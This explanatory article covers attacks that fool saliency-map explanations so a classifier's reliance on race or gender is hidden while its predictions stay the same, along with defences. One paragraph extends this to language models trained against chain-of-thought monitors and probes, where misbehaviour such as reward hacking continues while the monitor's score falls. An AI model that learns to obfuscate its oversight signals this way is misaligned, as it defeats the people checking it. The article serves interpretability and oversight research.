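# Saliency manipulation as an early case of optimizing against interpretability signals

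## Saliency maps and what it means to train against a signal

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score that is meant to show how much that part mattered to a model's prediction. The parts are pixels for an image classifier and columns for a model that reads tables. Image maps are usually displayed as heatmaps over the picture. Researchers developed saliency maps to inspect neural networks, whose weights are too numerous and entangled to read directly. From 2017 on, some researchers also used the maps in training, penalizing a model whenever its map highlighted the wrong parts of the input. Some did this to correct the model, and others to show that such a penalty can produce a misleading map.

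Saliency manipulation experiments are an early case of training a model against a signal, meaning any reading that people use to oversee the model. The problem is that such training may change only the reading, though it may also change what the model does.

Suppose a lender trains a neural network on past loan applications. Before the network is deployed, its developer computes saliency maps for a few hundred applicants and finds that the race column scores near the top in most of them. She can improve the maps in two ways. She can remove the network's reliance on race, which probably means finding other columns that stand in for it, such as postcode, and accepting different decisions for some applicants and perhaps some loss of accuracy. Or she can keep training the network until the race column scores near zero while its decisions stay the same. A regulator who asks for accuracy figures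 and saliency maps will receive satisfactory ones in both cases.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe the same situation with an income-prediction system, and they carried out the manipulation on real income data. They say the regulator cannot detect the bias, because that would take the original model or the training data, and owners seldom disclose either. This is a little too pessimistic, since a regulator who can run the model on altered applications has other tests to try, but it is true of a regulator who only reads saliency maps.

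### Computing a map

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes a score S_c(x), called a logit, for each class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k). The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The lender's network might have two classes, "repays" and "defaults".

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, S_c(x) = w·x + b, where S_c is the logit for class c and the size of each weight in w gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives ∂S_c/∂x_i at that image. The map consists of the absolute values of these derivatives, which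 can all be computed in a single backward pass. For a related technique that generates an image typical of a class, Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because the probability of a class can rise merely from a fall in the scores of the other classes.

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in an input, but the lender wants to know which inputs decided the case. An applicant's income may be so high that another thousand dollars makes no difference, even though income decided the case. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a minimal example of this problem. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so the saliency map assigns no importance to x, even though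 x is the function's only input.

Integrated gradients, the method they propose, repairs this. One chooses a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, moves in a straight line from x′ to x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output for the class in question. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the whole change in the output, because the scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

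*SmoothGrad* addresses a different defect, which is that input gradients tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the derivative for a single pixel can change sharply between two images that no person could tell apart. Their method adds random noise to the image, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

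*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. In an image classifier, this layer produces a set of grids, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each grid, averages it over the grid's positions to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks mainly used in the paper, but it separates the cat in a picture from the dog beside it.

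*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the logit backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, so that the shares in every layer add up to the original logit, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains. A pixel's share can be negative, which means that the pixel counted against the class.

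Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a good method should give the same map for any two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, even if their weights differ. They call this implementation invariance. Input gradients and integrated gradients have this property, and so does SmoothGrad, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). LRP lacks it, so two networks that treat every possible applicant identically may still produce different LRP maps, which matters to anyone who wants to alter a map.

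### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually uses, while plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Plausibility is easily mistaken for faithfulness, and part of the early literature came close to making that mistake. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare their maps with, so they followed earlier work and judged them partly by visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail this test. Smilkov and colleagues did acknowledge that the ugly speckle in raw gradients might be a true description of what the network does.

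Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a saliency map can look convincing without reflecting what the model has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. They recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that describes what a network has learned should degrade as the learned weights are removed. Input gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the backward pass, produced the same maps throughout. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

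Faithfulness is a relation between the map and the model, so nobody can establish it by looking at the map alone. This is a bigger problem for the lender than for someone who sorts photographs of birds, because a compliance officer hopes to see a low score on race and will find a map that shows one plausible whether or not it is faithful.

In the test of Adebayo and colleagues, a method passes if its maps depend on the model's weights. This dependence is clearly necessary for faithfulness, but it also lets a developer change the map by changing the weights.

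### Putting the signal into the loss

Training a network means adjusting its weights, in many small steps, so as to lower a number called the loss. To train against a signal, a developer adds a second term:

L = L_task + λ·L_signal

The first term rewards correct predictions. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the right label. The second term rewards a particular reading of the signal. If the signal is a saliency map and the term penalizes high scores on chosen features, it is an attribution penalty. The lender's developer could use the squared input gradient on the race column, averaged over all applicants in the training data. The number λ sets how heavily the second term counts relative to the first. At zero, the map has no influence on training, and at a very high value, training produces a clean map even if the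 predictions become less accurate. The second term's push on the signal is optimization pressure. Adding this term requires no special training method, because the maps described above are computed from the weights, so the training algorithm can work out how each weight affects the map just as it does for the predictions.

In a linear model, the penalty works as an honest developer intends, because the gradient on the race column is the weight on that column. Reducing the gradient to zero therefore removes the weight too. The weight on postcode may grow to compensate, but that is a separate problem. A deep network has no single weight for race, so training can lower the penalty in many ways, some of which leave the network's reliance on race unchanged.

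A developer can use the same formula to correct a network or to hide something about it. Heo and colleagues write their objective for deceiving people as a classification loss plus λ times a penalty on the map. In one version, the penalty is the mean squared difference between the map and a target pattern, with ones where the developer wants high importance and zeros where she does not. An honest developer who wants no importance on race could use the same expression with a zero in the race column, and researchers trying to improve their models have used penalties of much the same kind. The formula also doesn't include the network's actual reliance on race. If the developer could measure that directly and put it in the loss, she would not need the map.

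The formula also covers signals other than saliency maps. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for a property, such as deception, in the numbers a model computes internally. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. A monitor is a system, often another language model, that reads this reasoning or the model's actions and flags misbehaviour, such as reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the task. When a language model learns from rewards, training raises a number instead of lowering one, so the developer subtracts the penalty, and the model earns its task reward minus λ times the monitor's score for misbehaviour. If the score falls but the misbehaviour continues, the result is obfuscation. The lender's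 second option obfuscates a saliency map in the same way.

### Goodhart's law

Economists described this problem long before anyone trained a network on its own explanations. Charles Goodhart wrote in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volume, lists the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. She was restating a remark the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had made the year before.

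Neither wording explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In each, someone optimizes a proxy in place of the goal.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Suppose the lender trains a hundred networks and keeps the one whose maps give race the lowest scores over a sample of applicants. Those low scores are partly due to luck in the sample, so the scores on race will probably be higher for new applicants. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with any inexact measure.

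The extremal variant arises when optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage when the damage is worst.

In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a machine learning example. Longer answers may tend to be better because having more to say increases both length and quality, but a system that selects for length then gets longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the teacher who raises a class's results by altering the grades.

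The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

From the regulator's side, the lender's second option is adversarial, since the developer wants something that the regulator does not. But some of the trouble remains even when the developer is honest. An honest developer who adds an attribution penalty is still acting on the proxy, as the teacher does with the grades, even if she hopes the effect will carry over to the goal. She may also push the weights into a region where saliency no longer tracks reliance, even though it did in ordinary networks. Neither failure requires the network to have a goal of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" only for a model that actively manipulates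 the proxy, and sets that case aside because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough. The image classifiers in the saliency experiments were even further from such a model, and their maps changed because the training algorithm lowered a penalty.

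## Why a saliency map can change while predictions do not

Accuracy measures a network's predictions on particular inputs, but those predictions don't fully determine its saliency maps. The logits contain information that the probabilities don't. The network would also produce outputs for inputs that never occur, and its slope at a point can be steep even if its output barely changes. A developer can use each of these properties to change the map, as formulas with one or two inputs can show.

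### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the lender's network gives an applicant logits of 3 for "repays" and 1 for "defaults", raising both by 10 multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by e¹⁰. The factor cancels, and the probabilities stay at 0.88 and 0.12. The amount added can vary from applicant to applicant, as long as it is the same for both classes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding any function g(x) to all the logits changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, so a developer can alter a saliency map built from those gradients without changing any probability.

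Let x₁ be race, coded as a number, let x₂ be income, and let the logits for "repays" and "defaults" be (x₁, 0). The network decides by race alone, and the gradient of the "repays" logit is (1, 0). Adding 50·x₂ to both logits makes them (x₁ + 50x₂, 50x₂). The gradient of the "repays" logit becomes (1, 50), so income makes up 98% of the map, but it still has no effect on any decision. A developer could also subtract x₁ from both logits, making them (0, −x₁) and leaving the map for "repays" blank. This is easier to catch, because the map for "defaults" now shows race. Adding the same term to both logits always leaves their gradients differing by (1, 0), but in the income example few readers would notice a difference of 1 next to a shared score of 50.

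Integrated gradients does not help when it is applied to a logit. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), it gives scores of 1 and 50, which add up to the logit's rise of 51, as completeness requires. Implementation invariance does not help either, because the two networks produce the same probabilities but different logits.

One remedy is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability:

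∂ log P_c/∂x_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x_i

Adding g to every logit adds ∂g/∂x_i to the first term and, because the probabilities P_k sum to one, the same amount to the sum, so the two additions cancel. In the example, the gradient of log P₁ is (1 − P₁, 0) before and after the change. But this map fades as the network becomes confident. At x₁ = 10 the score for race is only 0.00005, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can easily swamp the gradients of very confident predictions. With two classes, the gradient of the difference between the logits is unaffected by g and does not fade with confidence. In the example, it is (1, 0) for every applicant.

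A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. If the change is measured on the logit, the test has the same problem. It would confirm the false map, because changing income from 1 to 0 lowers the first logit by 50, while doing the same to race lowers it by 1. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

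Logit gradients in ordinary networks often pick out the object in the picture, even though they could be arbitrary without affecting the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits accidentally model the images themselves. exp(S_c(x)) can be read as proportional to how common the image x is within class c, which makes softmax an application of Bayes' rule. Adding the function g changes this implied distribution but not the classification. To test the idea, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that made the implied distribution either more or less like the real one. A closer match gave cleaner gradients, and a worse match gave the noisiest ones. They also used each network's gradients to choose unimportant pixels to remove from images, then tested the standard network on the altered images.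 The closely matched network's gradients chose these pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did.

This is awkward for saliency maps because it suggests that they look informative partly because they reflect what images are like, and this information can come from a different network. The closely matched network was less accurate than the standard one (72.2% against 78.0%), and the experiment does not explain why ordinary training would produce any match. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can.

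### Behaviour outside the data

Even when a saliency map is computed from probabilities instead of logits, the predictions do not determine it if some inputs never vary independently. Suppose the lender's files record income twice, once from the applicant and once from the employer, and the two figures always agree, so that x₁ = x₂. A network might compute its score as 2x₁, as 2x₂ or as 102x₁ − 100x₂. An applicant with an income of 3 scores 6 in each case, but the gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (102, −100). The three functions differ only when the two figures disagree. For example, they give 2, 0 and 102 on the file (1, 0). This difference is off-data behaviour, meaning what a model computes on inputs unlike any in its training or test data, and no test set drawn from the lender's files can reveal it.

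Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions inside the D-dimensional space of possible inputs, and that d is much smaller than D. Photographs are the usual example, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise and real pictures vary in comparatively few ways. The surface must also contain its own limit points, and the classifier g must have bounded derivatives. Then for any target map hᵗ there exists another classifier that gives exactly the same output as g everywhere on the surface, and whose own map h satisfies

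(1/D) Σ_i (h_i(x) − hᵗ_i(x))² ≤ d/D

at every point x of the surface, once one has scaled both maps to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The two classifiers have the same training, validation and test loss. The proof covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

The proof uses the fact that two functions with equal values on the surface also have equal slopes along it. This fixes the slopes in d directions but leaves them free in the D − d directions that lead away from the surface. One can add to g a term that is zero on the surface and grows at any chosen rate away from it, and Anders and colleagues show how to patch such terms together smoothly over the whole surface. The new map can therefore differ from the target only in d directions, by at most 1 in each, and averaging over all D directions gives the bound.

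The bound is weaker than it looks. For FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images with 784 pixels each, Anders and colleagues estimated the surface with 30 dimensions, which would make the bound, d/D, about 0.04. If a target map gives 30 pixels a score of 0.5 and all the others zero, a blank map misses it by only 0.01 on the same measure, well within the bound. The result is strong because the match is exact in the other 754 directions. It shows that such functions exist, but only experiments can show whether training finds them.

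In real data, the two income columns would rarely match exactly. The function 102x₁ − 100x₂ equals 2x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂), so if the two incomes differ by 0.01, its score differs from that of 2x₁ by 1. The more the columns differ, the less the developer can change the saliency map without changing the predictions.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank whose classifier has a weight of 0.9 on gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a column for taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4·income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the classifier's output without changing any decision. This changes the weights on gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender's share of the saliency map falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. The bank cannot lower gender's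 own score of 0.9, because no other column determines gender, but it can make the other scores so much larger that gender looks unimportant to people who read the map by comparing scores.

Anders and colleagues propose a defence called tangent-space projection, which keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the data. With duplicate income columns, the data run in the direction (1, 1), and projecting a gradient (a, b) onto that direction gives ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2). The gradients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (102, −100) all become (1, 1). The bank's two classifiers also share a projected map, (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), in which gender again has the largest score. Any two classifiers that agree on the data surface must have the same projected map, because the projected gradient describes how the output changes from one possible applicant to another.

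Nobody knows the surface that images lie on, so researchers have to estimate its directions at each image. For FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional plane to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, because even the nearest neighbours are quite different pictures. Anders and colleagues instead trained networks to compress and reconstruct the photographs and used the directions in which the reconstructions could vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the same task for ImageNet, a much larger collection, as computationally demanding and challenging. Saliency maps projected onto the estimated directions were considerably harder to manipulate than raw ones, even when the manipulation targeted the projected maps directly.

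### Hidden facts and open ones

The map (102, −100) may not be misleading, since it correctly describes a function that responds strongly to each income column when the other is held fixed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same difficulty for Shapley values, another way of scoring features. If we reveal an applicant's features to the model one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when we reveal that feature, averaged over all possible orders. The result depends on what we assume about the features still hidden. In the interventional version, which is "true to the model", they vary independently of the revealed ones, while in the observational version, which is "true to the data", they keep their usual correlations.

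For an applicant at (1, 1), with average incomes of zero, the interventional formula gives the three functions the scores (2, 0), (0, 2) and (102, −100), the same as their gradients. The observational formula gives all three functions (1, 1), because revealing either column reveals the other. So in this example, tangent-space projection and observational Shapley values give the same result.

The observational version can credit a feature the model never uses, while the interventional version evaluates the model on applicants who could not exist. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub website, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of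 default far more, since changing a feature the model doesn't use has no effect on its prediction. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking identified more of those 40.

A regulator needs to know whether the forbidden feature varies independently of the others in the data. In the bank's files, a man and a woman can have the same income and pay the same taxes, yet the classifier gives them scores that differ by 1.8. Its reliance on gender is therefore visible in its decisions about real applicants, but the manipulated map hides it.

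In a city where race and postcode coincide exactly, a network that reads only postcode and one that reads only race treat every applicant identically. A map that points to postcode is accurate for the first network, but nobody can tell from the applicants' files alone which network the lender has. The difference will matter only if the lender expands to a place where race and postcode no longer coincide exactly. Even an accurate map could still mislead a regulator who takes a low score on race to mean that race makes no difference to who gets a loan. Observational scores would give race credit here, and Chen and colleagues suggest using them to detect a model's implicit dependence on a feature that its developer has excluded.

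### Ripples

A network's slope can also change far more than its output does on ordinary inputs. Suppose we add the term ε·sin(x/ε²) to any output, with ε = 0.01. The sine stays between −1 and 1, so the output changes by at most 0.01. The term's derivative is (1/ε)·cos(x/ε²), which swings between −100 and 100 and completes a cycle every 0.0006 units of x. Srinivas and Fleuret use a ripple of this kind to show that two models with nearly the same loss can have very different loss gradients, so moving from logits to log-probabilities gives no protection. Projection does not help either if the ripple runs along the data. Something like this may occur without manipulation because, as Smilkov and colleagues observe, the usual training methods give no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly.

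SmoothGrad removes the ripple because its noisy copies fall on rising and falling stretches alike. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the ripple's average slope is its slope at x multiplied by exp(−σ²/(2ε⁴)). Even for σ = 0.001, this factor is e⁻⁵⁰, which reduces a slope of 100 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Smilkov and colleagues recommend much stronger noise, between 10% and 20% of the input's range.

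The result does not depend on the sine. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that averaging a model's gradients over Gaussian noise gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. It follows that if two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their averaged slopes with respect to any one input variable differ by at most about 0.8·ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, that is 0.08. However, the averaged map describes the blurred model, and blurring mixes in outputs for inputs that lie away from the data. Averaging also leaves the map for 102x₁ − 100x₂ unchanged, because that function's gradient is the same everywhere.

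These figures also require infinitely many noisy copies. With SmoothGrad's 50 copies, the ripple would leave a random error of about 10 in the slope, and reducing that error to 0.1 would take half a million copies. Comparing the outputs at x − 0.1 and x + 0.1 takes much less computation. The ripple can change the difference between those outputs by at most 0.02, which changes the estimated slope by at most 0.1.

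A developer can rule out ripples by limiting how sharply the network bends. The relevant mathematics comes from work on a different attack, in which someone alters the image and leaves the network alone. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed a photograph of a dog so slightly that the network's output stayed nearly constant, while its map came to resemble that of a cat. They trace this to curvature. Consider all the inputs that share one output value, and let h be the gradient scaled to length one. For two such inputs p and p₀ that lie close together,

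‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(p, p₀) ≤ β·C·d(p, p₀)

d is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along which the output stays constant, λ_max is the largest curvature of the set of inputs with that output in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires that the gradient not shrink to zero near p and that the network use softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth version of ReLU that approaches ReLU as β grows. A smaller β lowers the curvature and makes the map more stable. For a network with a single layer, Dombrowski and colleagues show that replacing ReLU with softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a suitable, nearly Gaussian noise. In their tests, both methods made maps substantially harder to manipulate by altering the image.

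Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) give a simpler bound in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They show that the gradient can change by at most H·L along a path of length L, where H is the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives on that path. They lower H by penalizing large weights, using softplus during training, or penalizing the second derivatives directly.

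Much the same reasoning limits what a developer can do by altering the model. Let r be the difference between the original and manipulated outputs as a single input varies. Suppose that r stays between −ε and ε and that its second derivative never exceeds H in magnitude. If r has slope s at some point, the slope can't fall to zero within a distance of s/H on either side, so r rises by at least s²/H over that stretch. Since r can rise by at most 2ε, s can be at most √(2εH). With ε = 0.01, a slope of 100 requires a second derivative of at least 500,000, and that of the sine ripple reaches 1,000,000. With the same ε and H = 10, the slopes of the two models can differ by no more than 0.45.

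### Models that agree everywhere nearby

A function's derivative at a point depends only on its values arbitrarily close to that point. If two models give identical probabilities throughout some neighbourhood of an applicant's file, including at points no applicant could occupy, their probability gradients at that file are identical too, however the models were trained. The same holds for integrated gradients of the probability if the models agree around the whole path from the baseline to the file, and for SmoothGrad if they agree wherever the noisy copies of the file can fall.

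*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that models with identical predicted classes can have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. For example, suppose the difference between the two logits is x₁ in one model and x₁·exp(50x₂) in another. These differences always have the same sign, so both models make the same decision for every input. At the input (1, 0), however, their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 50). Comparing probabilities is therefore a stricter test of whether someone has altered a model than comparing decisions or accuracy.

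The limit also covers only signals that one can compute from the probabilities, which leaves out layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and activation probes.

A developer who changes a probability-gradient map must therefore also change some probabilities close to the input. With the ripple, the change is tiny. With duplicate income columns, it appears only in files that the lender never receives. A regulator who can query the network could look for the change by raising x₁ by 0.1 and leaving x₂ alone, which adds 0.2 to the score 2x₁ and 10.2 to the score 102x₁ − 100x₂. She would learn that the two networks differ on an applicant who cannot exist, but she could not infer from the 10.2 increase how the network treats real applicants.

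## Training image classifiers to display a chosen map

Even if a network with a false saliency map and unchanged predictions exists, ordinary training may never find it. Heo and colleagues tried to find one by further training three image classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, with a penalty on their saliency maps. Others had already trained these classifiers to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Earlier attacks altered a single picture to change its map, whereas this method altered the network once and changed its maps for thousands of pictures not used in its training.

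### Four penalties

The training objective is a classification loss plus λ times a penalty. The penalty depends on h(w), the network's map for the correct class at its current weights w. Three of the four versions of the penalty also use h(w₀), the fixed map from the original network.

The location penalty pulls the map towards a fixed pattern m:

(1/d) Σ_j (h_j(w) − m_j)²

Here d is the number of scores in the map. Heo and colleagues set m_j to 1 in a frame around the edge of the picture and to 0 elsewhere. The frame takes up a seventh of the width or height on each side, so it covers 24/49 of the picture.

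The top-k penalty takes the k positions that scored highest in the original map, a set written P_k(w₀), and adds up their scores in the new one:

Σ_{j∈P_k(w₀)} |h_j(w)|

Training lowers this sum by moving the highlights off those positions, and they may go anywhere else.

The third penalty uses the map's centre of mass, C(h) = Σ_j p_j·h_j / Σ_j h_j, where p_j is the position of score j. The penalty is −‖C(h(w)) − C(h(w₀))‖, so training lowers it by moving the centre of mass as far as possible from its original position.

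Heo and colleagues call these three versions passive fooling, since they make the map uninformative without making it tell any particular story. In active fooling, the map for one class takes the place of the map for another:

(1/2d) Σ_j [(h_{c₁,j}(w) − h_{c₂,j}(w₀))² + (h_{c₂,j}(w) − h_{c₁,j}(w₀))²]

The two classes, c₁ and c₂, were African elephants and fire engines. This penalty requires pictures that contain both, so the researchers tiled ImageNet photographs of the two classes into 1,300 composites. They varied the positions so that the network could not memorize where to put the highlights. They used 1,100 composites for the penalty and kept 200 for testing. They still computed the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which they considered essential for keeping the network accurate.

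They applied each penalty to either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Penalizing LRP's pixel scores directly did not work well, so they penalized the relevance scores at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM also operates, and found that the pixel scores changed too.

### Success rates and accuracy

The fooling success rate is the percentage of test images whose maps meet a numerical criterion. For the location penalty, the mean squared difference between map and pattern must fall below 0.2. Heo and colleagues set these thresholds by looking at the maps at successive stages of training and choosing the value at which the manipulation seemed to have worked.

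The location threshold is fairly lenient. A map with the same score everywhere can get no lower than 0.25, so it fails. But a map with a score of 1 throughout the frame and 0.6 throughout the interior reaches 0.18 and counts as a success, although a reader would still see considerable importance on the object.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper wanted a more direct measure, such as the rank correlation between the maps before and after manipulation. The authors replied that a low correlation would show that the highlights had moved, but not that they had moved to the frame. Both points seem right, and reporting both measures would have taken little extra work.

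The table gives the results for the location penalty on Grad-CAM, with success rates measured on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct.

| Network | Success rate | Top-1 accuracy before | Top-1 accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

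The largest drop in accuracy, 1.9 percentage points for ResNet50, amounts to 950 of the 50,000 images in the full validation set. This is a net figure, so more predictions may have changed, since a network can correct some errors while making new ones.

Active fooling was less dependable. On VGG19, the maps for elephants and fire engines mostly swapped, but on DenseNet121 the swap failed almost completely, even though Heo and colleagues set λ to 15 for that network and to 2 for the other two. The reviewer also doubted whether composites of a single pair of classes show much about two objects in an ordinary photograph, a question Heo and colleagues left to future work.

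They checked whether the swap had damaged recognition of the two classes, using the 50 validation images available for each. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the number of correct answers changed by four images or fewer. In the twelfth, for a VGG19 manipulated through LRP, it fell from 47 to 39. They attributed such differences to the small samples. That is possible with twelve comparisons, though the fall of eight images is at least twice as large as any other change.

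### Maps that changed less

Penalizing the maps from one saliency method also altered the maps from others. Training against LRP changed Grad-CAM maps considerably, more than training against Grad-CAM changed LRP maps. A regulator who computes a second kind of map might therefore notice a discrepancy, depending on which method the developer trained against and which one the regulator chooses.

SmoothGrad's maps were much harder to change, and changing them lowered top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10%. This fits the earlier result that averaging limits how far slopes can change while outputs stay the same. However, Heo and colleagues penalized the plain gradient map and used SmoothGrad only to view the result, so a developer who penalized the averaged map itself might change it with less loss of accuracy. Another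 reviewer of the paper, who had been leaning towards rejection, called SmoothGrad's resistance a very important finding because it shows a real difference between explanation methods.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, did not prevent the manipulation. A ResNet50 trained this way classified such images better, and it kept that gain when the location penalty moved its Grad-CAM maps to the frame. Heo and colleagues also added small random noise to the weights, hoping that a manipulated network would react differently from an ordinary one. Its accuracy fell at much the same rate, and its maps stayed false. A third reviewer had asked whether further training on the original objective would remove the manipulation. The noise test does not settle this, because random noise has no tendency to push the weights back towards an accurate map.

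In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) repeated the frame experiment on four networks, training each for one pass through the data. To measure how much several kinds of map changed, they computed the mean squared difference between the old and new maps on 5,000 images, with all maps scaled between 0 and 1. For Grad-CAM, the difference was 0.10 on a DenseNet, 0.23 on a ResNet, 0.25 on an Inception network and 0.11 on a ConvNeXt.

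They also tested a version of Grad-CAM that takes the gradient of one logit minus the mean of all the others. Adding the same function to every logit, one of the ways to produce a false map described earlier, doesn't affect this version. On unmanipulated networks, it gives almost exactly the same maps as Grad-CAM. After the manipulation, its maps had moved by only 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04 on the first three networks, but by 0.12 on the ConvNeXt, slightly more than Grad-CAM's.

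Piland and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's weakness to its use of a single logit, but their figures suggest that this explains at most part of it. Grad-CAM++, a variant with a more elaborate weighting, also uses a single logit, yet it moved by only 0.03, 0.06 and 0.04 on the first three networks. On the ConvNeXt, it did worse than either of the other methods, at 0.15.

### Did the network change, or only its map?

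The new maps could still be correct, since a network trained under the top-k penalty may have stopped using the regions it used before and switched to other parts of the object. The first NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar doubt about the submission in which Heo and colleagues called the manipulated maps wrong. The reviewer was not convinced either way, and noted that even a very small amount of attention on the relevant parts might be enough for the classifier.

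The authors answered with a deletion test. Their measure was the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. One destroys the regions of an image one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and records the network's output f for the class after each step. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ as the image after k deletions,

AOPC = (1/(L+1)) Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

averaged over many images. Suppose the output starts at 10, and two deletions in one order take it to 4 and then 2. The AOPC is (0 + 6 + 8)/3, or about 4.7. If the opposite order takes it to 9 and then 2, the AOPC is only 3, since the important region went last. A good map gives a high value.

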